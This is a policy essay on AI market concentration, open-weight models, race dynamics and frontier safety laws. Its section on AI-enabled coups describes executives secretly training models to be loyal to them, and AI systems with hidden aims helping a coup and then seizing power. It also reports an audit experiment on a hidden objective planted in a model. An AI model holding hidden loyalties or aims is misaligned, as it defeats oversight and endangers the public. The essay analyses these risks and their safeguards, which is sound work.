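Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. The risk is higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will hurry. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If *μ* is 10 and *e* is 1, and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

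These percentages depend heavily on *μ*, which nobody knows for real AI, and they aren't forecasts. At *μ* = 1, a team can gain as much by abandoning all caution as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. At *μ* = 5, even five bitter rivals who knew nothing about anyone's capability would choose complete safety. The model also assumes that only first place counts and that caution always costs speed. It leaves out customers who might prefer a safer product, and courts and regulators that could punish a careless developer before the race ends. The real industry has some of each, but according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier developers were worried enough about competitive pressure in July 2026 to ask for government help with pacing AI.

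The model's *n* counts only teams that could finish first, so start-ups building products on downloaded weights do not add to it. Open weights matter more because they can shrink the leader's lead. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's caution equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to complete safety. Anything that helps the second team catch up, such as published weights, distillation or smuggled chips, therefore makes the leader less careful. This is probably the model's best argument for tighter access. The same result also suggests that a merger of two American developers would help little if a Chinese one remained close behind.

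Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest building trust, sharing technology and agreeing to take more care, which is also the idea behind the agreed slowdown. In their model, two teams take no risks when *e*, which measures how much each minds losing to the other, is 0.5 and neither knows anyone's capabilities. Mergers may therefore be unnecessary if rivals can learn to mind losing less.

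The model leaves out what the winner does next. An AI that works as its owner intended counts as a success, even if the owner uses it to take over the country.

### A small group with the best AI

Some safety researchers count such a takeover among the worst possible outcomes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy and perhaps keep it indefinitely. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

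Every ruler so far has needed other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can disobey orders or leak plans. AI could remove this check if a head of state replaced those people with systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could also secretly train its systems to be loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to each new generation, until the army was using loyal systems. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most powerful AI to themselves.

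Market concentration matters most for exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of frontier developers, and they think a government might merge those that remain. A developer that had automated AI research might also pull far ahead of the others. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years did. In that case, the gap between the leader and a rival four months behind would be about as large as the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2.

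On this view, leaving only one careful developer could be the most dangerous arrangement, even though it would end the race in Armstrong's model. No outsider would have the expertise to audit it, the government and the army would have no other supplier, and no competitor would push it to share its best models. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could slow the race, spend more on safety and better protect its weights from theft. They advise against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

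Safety researchers are likely to disagree about that condition. Those who mainly fear losing control of AI may accept more concentration to prevent that than those who mainly fear the people who control AI. The two dangers can also compound each other. Someone planning a coup would have to give AI systems enormous power and remove the humans who might have kept them in check. Davidson and colleagues warn that systems with hidden aims of their own might help with the coup and then take power themselves.

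### Checks on the people in charge

They propose checks that begin inside the companies. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and tell outsiders what rules the models follow. Their security should protect against their own chief executives as well as foreign spies. For example, a developer could log all use of models that lack safeguards and split training among separate teams so that no one person could insert a secret loyalty.

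Independent auditors would then look for hidden loyalties, which would require deep access. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, teams tried to discover an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model. Those with the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Published weights alone may not be enough for such an audit.

Davidson and colleagues say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. They particularly favor contracts in which a company limits what a government may do with its AI. Such limits were tested in February 2026, when, PPC Land reports, Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the designation.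 Anthropic was able to refuse the government, though at considerable risk to its business. But a government with several suppliers can turn to one with fewer scruples, so having more suppliers can weaken this check even as it guards against a disloyal supplier.

Antitrust progressives would recognize some of the remedies. To reduce the risk of a coup, Davidson and colleagues want separate companies to adapt models and sell access to them, and they would discourage AI developers from designing their own chips. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a similar separation of the industry's layers to make competition fairer. But a coup is a narrower concern than monopoly. Three developers could open themselves to auditors, monitor one another and build models that refuse to help anyone plotting a coup, and still overcharge start-ups and dominate lobbying in Washington. These safeguards also wouldn't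 help a nurse whose shifts are assigned by an app.

The proposals from Davidson and colleagues also depend heavily on insiders. When a capability is too dangerous to publish, they would share it with people such as company employees, auditors and officials from different branches of government. That spreads power well beyond one executive, but AI ethics critics already object that a small circle of experts and companies makes too many of the decisions. Davidson and colleagues also treat heads of state and generals as potential threats, so libertarians have less reason to complain that the proposals put too much trust in the state.

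Davidson and colleagues would give open-weights advocates part of what they want. They think developers can safely make most capabilities public, and that strategic skill should usually be widely available so that nobody can outplan everyone else. They would keep military capabilities restricted and give defenders a head start with hacking tools. But open weights would offer the least protection in the situation Davidson and colleagues fear most, where AI starts to improve itself as fast as Davidson thinks it might. At the current pace, a free model a few months behind the best one is still a useful counterweight, but in that situation a few months could leave everyone who relies on the free model far behind.

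## Do open weights reduce concentration?

A free model that trails the best closed one by a few months can restrain prices only if customers find it good enough and switch, as many now do. Open-weight models handled about a fifth of the traffic in mid-2025 on a platform that passes requests to many companies' models, and more than half on a similar platform by August 2026. The market for models has become less concentrated as a result, at least by volume. It's hard to find a similar change in chips or cloud computing, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the website where developers publish nearly every open model.

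### How far behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given open model. It uses an index designed for comparing models released at different times. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

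A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Comparing models at release is fairer, and by that measure open models have not clearly narrowed the gap since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

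Open-weight models had closed most of the gap with closed models by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared models on four tests and scaled the scores so that the best result in each period was 100. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

Other estimates of the gap vary with what they test. The research group Epoch AI has published several, listed by date in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* bases its estimate on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

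| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills such as hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
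| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model | About 6 months |

The difference between public and private benchmark results is a reason to distrust the smallest estimates of the gap between open and closed models. Public questions circulate online, so a developer can train on them, knowingly or not, and make its model look better than it is. This may inflate the scores of open models more than those of closed ones, or closed models may just handle unfamiliar work better. Either way, a customer with unusual problems probably faces a gap of more than three months.

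Raschka also notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. That matters more to people who worry about one company pulling far ahead in research than to a company that wants to sort invoices. If an open model could already do that job, it still can, and closed developers can charge a large premium only for work that open models can't yet do.

### Who uses open models, and what they pay

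The most careful study of use and prices, now a year old, is Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). It examined OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. On average, closed models processed 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens and brought in over 95 percent of the revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open models and scored only around 10 percent higher on the main benchmarks.

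Nagle and Yue's research is the source of the $25 billion saving that Ramaswamy and Perault cite. They looked for cases where a customer used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that switching would have saved those customers between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. They scaled this up to the whole market in three ways, using a market survey, Google's published token counts and OpenAI's estimated revenue. The estimates ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion, and they preferred $24.8 billion.

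Generalizing from OpenRouter to the whole market is a large step. The platform carried just under 1 percent of the market, and the data cover only May to September 2025, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. Customers choose OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so they may be unusually willing to try open models. On the other hand, the data leave out everyone who runs an open model on their own machines. They also leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are a large part of the business. Nagle has a position at the Linux Foundation, which campaigns for open models, though the finding that customers mostly avoided them does not help that campaign.

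Nagle and Yue couldn't tell why customers stayed with closed models. They suggest that the cost of switching, trust in a familiar brand and reluctance to use foreign models may be reasons. If so, customers spent part of the $24.8 billion on something they wanted.

Whatever held customers back from open-weight models has since weakened. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports figures from Vercel, which runs a similar service. Open-weight models processed 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August 2026, and the average price of a token fell by 23.2 percent. This doesn't show that any developer cut its prices, because the average also drops when customers move to cheaper models.

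OpenRouter appears to have changed even more. SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), a set of AI-generated summaries of a Hugging Face announcement, says open models' share of tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 percent in a year, with open models priced at about a quarter of closed ones. AI summaries are a poor source for this figure, but other data also suggest heavy use of open models. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week ending November 22, the Chinese models among OpenRouter's nine most used processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens.

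Open models have a smaller share of revenue than of tokens because they are cheaper. In 2025, closed models had 80 percent of tokens at six times the price of open models, which works out to 96 percent of revenue and agrees with what Nagle and Yue found. If open models now have 72 percent of the platform's tokens at a quarter of the price of closed models, they bring in about 39 percent of revenue, and closed developers still take the other 61 percent.

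Price comparisons also depend on which models they include. The average open model is cheap partly because it is small. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Perhaps competition from open models has pushed OpenAI's price down, or perhaps a model this good is expensive to run. Other companies can now run Kimi themselves, and the price they charge for it would help to distinguish these explanations.

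All of these figures come from a small part of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". He tracks start-ups that specialize in running open models. One of them, Fireworks, said in the fall that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models alone. OpenRouter's entire traffic averages 30 trillion a day over a week. Lambert has not seen the largest cloud companies disclose how much of their customers' use goes to open models.

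### An index that depends on what it counts

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

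Suppose three closed developers have 40, 30 and 20 percent of the market for access to models, and ten hosts, meaning companies that run open models for paying customers, have 1 percent each. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 10 = 2,910. If open models then improve, and the closed developers fall to 30, 25 and 15 percent while each host grows to 3 percent, the index falls to 900 + 625 + 225 + 90 = 1,840, still just above the threshold.

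If all ten hosts run models from one developer, the developer's share, counted by who made the model, rises from 10 to 30 percent, and the index falls only from 3,000 to 2,650. This scenario is plausible. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes the use of open models as "brutally concentrated" despite the large number available, and two DeepSeek models had held the top two places on OpenRouter for five weeks by late November.

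The count by host is a better guide to prices, because the developer of an open model can't raise the price of a version that ten hosts already have. The count by developer is better for judging how many customers a hidden flaw would affect, or how many would be left waiting for new versions if the developer stopped publishing.

The cloud market has its own concentration index. If three cloud companies hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the market, that index is 3,450. If the hosts rent from those companies in the same proportions as everyone else, it stays at 3,450 however far the index for models falls.

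### Why a free model can enrich the same suppliers

In July 2024, NTIA judged that open weights were "unlikely to substantially impact the advanced foundation model industry", because training still required so much compute. It expected more competition among applications. It also warned that a variety of open models could make the industry look more competitive than it was, while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled people.

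The first judgment has held up only in part, less well than NTIA's warning about compute. Closed developers still set the frontier, as NTIA expected, and by Raschka's measure open models are about as far behind at release as they were that summer. But NTIA did not foresee how much customers would use models a few months behind the frontier, or that the best of these models would come from Chinese companies.

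Cloud companies saw early how they could profit from open models. When Microsoft agreed in 2023 to offer Meta's Llama 2, a journalist asked why it would support a product that might make OpenAI less valuable. A Microsoft spokesperson replied that offering a choice of models would help extend the company's position as the leading cloud for AI work, according to an article that NTIA cites.

Developers of open models also need other companies' servers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights let Moonshot spread its model through other companies' data centers. This suited Moonshot, which was short of chips, but it also gave some of the business to companies that already had them.

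Anyone with a consumer graphics card can do a good deal of useful work without renting cloud computing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on such a card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. These users probably still depend on Nvidia for the card.

Open weights can also help new chipmakers. A start-up with an unusual chip can't run Claude on it without Anthropic's agreement, but it can download an open model and sell access to it the same day. Groq and Cerebras, two of the hosts that Nagle and Yue list, both design their own chips. They are the best evidence that open models can spread competition to chipmaking, but that evidence is limited because Nvidia later licensed Groq's technology and recruited its engineers, in a deal that resembles the reverse acquihires that Warren and her colleagues complained about.

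The Justice Department has examined the Groq deal, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which is based on Reuters reporting. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors too. The investigation, which began under President Biden, isn't evidence that Nvidia broke the law.

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the site the "home shelf" of open models and notes that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion. At that rate, the price equals less than two weeks of revenue. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, write that every major open-weight release already appears on Hugging Face and that OpenRouter can pass requests for these models to more than 80 providers.

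The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key point in the distribution of AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and has promised that the site will keep supporting other chip and cloud suppliers.

If the deal goes through, Nvidia, which dominates chips, will own the main public library of open models, even with 80 competing hosts. Most people look for models there first. Although Nvidia could not take back models that people have already downloaded or stop developers from publishing new ones elsewhere, it could decide which models appear at the top of the site and which chips they run on most easily.

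### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists and lawyers think the market for models would tend toward monopoly even if nobody behaved badly, because one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. Such a market is called a natural monopoly. Suppose a model costs *F* to train and *c* to run for each answer. One firm that supplies *Q* answers spends *F* + *cQ*. Two firms that split the customers spend 2*F* + *cQ* together, because each has to train a model. Competition between them may also push prices down toward *c*, and at that price neither can recover what it spent on training.

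Narechania made this argument about machine learning in 2022, and he and Sitaraman later used it in their case for regulating AI like a railroad or utility. Training a model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs very little. They also think a popular product collects more data from its users, which improves the model and attracts more users.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) replied in the *Minnesota Law Review* with *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, so they defend the market without thinking AI is harmless. They accept that training is expensive but compare its cost with the size of the market. They suggest that GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spent perhaps $5 billion on answering users and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On those figures, one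 developer would spend $6 billion to serve OpenAI's customers, while four developers who each trained a model would together spend $9 billion. The duplicated training would be wasteful, but the revenue would cover it.

Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that matching the best model six months later costs far less than building it first, because training methods keep improving and each further step in ability takes many times more compute. They write that the railroads would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on V3, a much better model.

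They also doubt that user data still matters much. Developers now improve models largely by having them practice on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and they can generate those problems without a large customer base. Prices have fallen as they would in a competitive market. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model in 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 a few months later.

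The reply is persuasive about models that trail the frontier, since the Chinese releases of 2026 match its prediction, but it is weaker on the cost of reaching the frontier. Goldstein and Salib attribute the leading developers' heavy losses mainly to spending on research and growth. But research, including failed experiments, is a fixed cost like the final training run, because a developer has to pay for it however many customers it has. Leaving it out understates *F*. Amodei also expected training costs to rise steeply, so the argument holds only if revenue keeps growing at a similar rate.

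User data may become important again, too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open ones in one area, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. Developers of open models often never see that feedback, because people use their models on somebody else's servers.

Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about market power in AI models for now. They argue that some temporary profit at the frontier encourages innovation and that price regulation would discourage it. But they limit their argument to general-purpose models, and concede in a footnote that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated. They also set aside what happens when one company owns several layers. That was Narechania and Sitaraman's main concern, so Narechania and Sitaraman could be wrong about models and still have a good case for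 separating cloud companies from model developers.

The White House once took a similar view of the market. In late 2025, David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, counted at least five major American frontier developers and said that if one failed, others would take its place. By July 2026 he was complaining about a duopoly in model revenue. The two statements are compatible, because five companies can have models of similar quality while two of them collect most of the revenue. He used the first to argue against bailing out an AI company and the second to argue against restricting open models.

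### Companies that closed after opening

Khan warned in 2024 that companies might open their models to attract developers and close them later. Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU, gave NTIA a similar warning, adding that a company might wait to close its model until smaller developers could no longer compete without it.

Meta has since done roughly what she described. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay that open source was the path forward for AI and that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through an API. Three months later, Meta was among the first signers of the letter in favor of open weights.

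Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds others. It built the popular Qwen family on open releases and still published the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025. But Epoch AI's data show that it offered Qwen3-Max, from that September, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the following spring, only through an API. A company that does this can use its free models to attract customers to the ones it sells.

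Other companies have instead moved toward open weights, as OpenAI did in 2025. Mistral kept its first Large model closed in 2024 but released the weights of Large 3 at the end of 2025. Moonshot sells access to a new model for a short time before releasing its weights. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and released the weights on November 4, the date Willison reports it had promised.

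Khan was right that openness can be temporary, but Meta's reversal did less damage than her warning implied. Developers who had built on Llama kept the versions they had, and many moved to Qwen, DeepSeek or Kimi for something newer. They could switch because several other companies were still publishing good models. If Moonshot and DeepSeek also began to keep their best models private, the remaining open models would fall further behind, and the closed developers would slowly regain their freedom to raise prices.

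### What would settle the matter

Better data could resolve much of this. The most obvious gap is that the large clouds don't report revenue and tokens separately for open and closed models. The hosts could also disclose whose servers and chips they use. With both, an economist could calculate the concentration index for models and for cloud from actual market shares and see whether the two move together.

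If open models put competitive pressure on closed ones, rather than just serving customers the closed developers don't want, closed developers should cut the prices of models with similar abilities in the few months after a strong open model appears. Those cuts should be larger than the cuts to models with no open rival. The comparison is necessary because costs fall all the time in this industry, so prices may drop even without competition from open models.

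Profit margins may be the most useful measure. If margins on models shrink while Nvidia and the large clouds keep or increase theirs, open weights will have moved profits from one concentrated layer to another. If margins shrink in chips and cloud too, Khan's hopes for openness will look better founded than Narechania and Sitaraman's doubts. Some of these companies publish company-wide profits, but few break them down finely enough to show which is happening. The FTC could require that breakdown with the same kind of order it used to study the cloud partnerships.

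## Do safety rules entrench large developers?

There are two ways a safety law could undo whatever free models have done to weaken the largest developers. It could impose a cost that a large company can easily pay and a small one can't, or it could require something that no company of any size can do after publishing its weights. An exemption for small firms would help only with the first problem.

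### Costs that don't shrink with the company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law costs each developer $10 million a year in staff, testing and outside auditors.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if it exempts firms below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 0.02% of revenue | 0.02% |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |

The exemption spares the smallest company, but a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million in revenue takes on a $10 million cost. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover that cost. To avoid this, it might delay a product or sell itself to a larger company. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would be little affected, since a year later the same cost would be only 1 percent of its revenue. The threshold is therefore a problem mainly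 for companies near it that grow slowly, and those are probably not the ones that threaten OpenAI.

Most frontier rules also depend on how much computation went into a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a chip that developers used for many models in 2024 and 2025, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour, and 10²⁶ operations would cost $140 million. A law that covered every developer above 10²⁵ would therefore cover start-ups that had raised one good round of funding, and more of them as chips got cheaper.

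David Sacks has made this complaint about Anthropic's proposals. In October 2026 he wrote that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the point on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That article notes that the leading models now take around 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold. Sacks did not estimate the cost of compliance. His objection is sound for a law based only on computation, but Anthropic's proposals also include a test of revenue or spending.

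The same duty can also cost a newcomer more than it costs a leader. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If that is right, the law added little to those companies' expenses, whereas a new developer would have to build a safety program from scratch. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company supports a rule because it burdens competitors more. But a company that already pays for safety testing has another reason to endorse the same rule, because without it careless competitors save that money.

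### Duties that nobody can carry out after release

Open developers can test a model before release as easily as closed developers can, so only duties that continue after release exclude them. A few words can determine whether a law contains such a duty. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. Open-weights advocates feared that this meant shutting down every copy in the world. Legislators then amended the bill to cover only copies the developer controlled, so an open developer could have complied by switching off its own machines.

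Drafters can also let a duty lapse when the developer publishes the weights. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their *unreleased* weights from theft. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has them maintain security measures until they publish or delete the weights.

Some duties are possible to meet after release but much riskier for an open developer than for a closed one. For example, a law may require the developer to take reasonable care that modified copies don't cause a disaster. A closed developer sees most modifications because customers make them through its service, while an open developer would have to anticipate what strangers might do.

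### What the laws and proposals require

| Text | Whom it covers | Main duties | What an open developer could not fully do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final text | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, reasonable care against mass harm, ability to shut down, yearly outside audit | Trace or control modified copies |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Nothing |
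| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Roughly the same companies as SB 53 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing obvious |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever their revenue | Testing, reduction of large-scale risks, incident reports, security | Recall a model |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework, the basis of its October bill | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Testing, outside evaluators, security, a risk report every six months | Restrict use of a model already released |

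SB 1047 had no revenue test, but it applied to a company only once it had spent $100 million on training. The hypothetical $10 million duty would have added at most 10 percent to such a company's training costs. A start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting somebody else's model had no duties under the bill. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its own model nor a cheaply adapted copy would help cause mass casualties or, for instance, a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

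This protected small companies that built on open models but discouraged large companies from publishing such models. Meta would have had to answer for other people's changes to Llama, though it could perhaps have satisfied a court with the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI later ran on its own open-weight model. So "impossible" overstates what SB 1047 demanded, but the legal risk fell mostly on open release.

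Some critics described the bill as harsher than it was. In August 2024, Jung told the FTC that the bill would create a state agency to license open-weight models. The bill at that time would have created a state office to receive developers' certificates of compliance, but nobody would have needed the office's permission to release a model. Legislators removed the office from the bill later that month.

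Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and so might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. Entrenchment of large companies was not his main argument. Exempting small developers to win over people who care about competition can therefore lose support among people who care about safety.

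SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires much less. Before it passed, its supporters raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish a basic report and tell the state about serious incidents. A developer that releases open weights can meet all of these requirements, and it is hard to see how such a light law could entrench anyone.

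The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 measured developers' size by their spending on training, with a threshold of $100 million. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which could have brought in companies that catch up cheaply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

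The EU sets its compute threshold at a tenth of California's and has no exemption based on revenue. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the union. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the EU threshold but below California's.

DeepSeek V3 falls below both. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active weight per token of training text. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model nearly as good as GPT-4o used about a third of the computation that triggers the European rules. This is good news for anyone worried about barriers to entry, but it also means that computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

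Below the threshold, the AI Act exempts freely licensed open models from some paperwork, though their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Above it, open developers get no special treatment and must look for large-scale risks and reduce them. The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could obey such an order by taking down its own download page and service, but it could not retrieve the copies that people already had.

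A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would apply the rules by company rather than by model. For example, they could cover any developer whose total yearly spending on research and development passed a set amount, and regulators would look mainly at the developer's procedures. This would exempt a start-up that trained one large model on a small budget. It would also miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, and Newsom made a similar complaint about SB 1047.

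### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, combines both kinds of trigger. It applies only to developers that have trained models above 10²⁵ FLOP and meet a size threshold of either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

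If Congress kept both parts of the trigger, most of the start-ups that Sacks worries about would stay exempt for a long time. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". The reporter disagreed, pointing out that a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars to build and that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably meet it.

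The spending test makes this more likely because it covers a company that has raised several billion dollars but hasn't sold anything yet, the most plausible kind of new challenger at the frontier. But a duty that costs $10 million would take 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget, so the expense is unlikely to decide whether the company succeeds. A long wait for an evaluator could hurt it more.

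The framework would have developers test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and AI that automates research in ways that make the other three worse. An outside evaluator would get the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its best models, then publish a review. Anthropic suggests that the government might license evaluators, assign them at random and pay them from a common industry fund, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. If contributions to the fund rose with revenue, the jump in costs at $500 million would also be smaller, though Anthropic proposes the fund only to keep evaluators independent.

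The October draft dropped most of these safeguards. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators would face no standards or licensing and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

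That would be bad for safety, but it would nearly eliminate the fixed-cost problem. A $50,000 audit keeps nobody out of the market, but it probably doesn't find much. Some objections to expensive audits are really objections to thorough ones, and exempting small firms addresses them better than giving everyone a cheap audit.

The draft would also make a model hard to block. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Hashim notes that the judge would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft had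 no provision for weighing the harm of not blocking the model.

Such a court order would treat open and closed developers alike before release, but after release only a closed developer could fully comply. The June framework has the same problem, because one of the powers it suggests for extreme cases is to make developers restrict the use of models they have already released. It would also require developers to report any malicious and unauthorized change to a model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. People often remove the safeguards from open models, and it isn't clear when a change to freely licensed weights would count as unauthorized. Neither document bans open release, but an open developer would have reason to ask for written clarification of what it must do about models it has already released and which changes it must report.

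### Licensing

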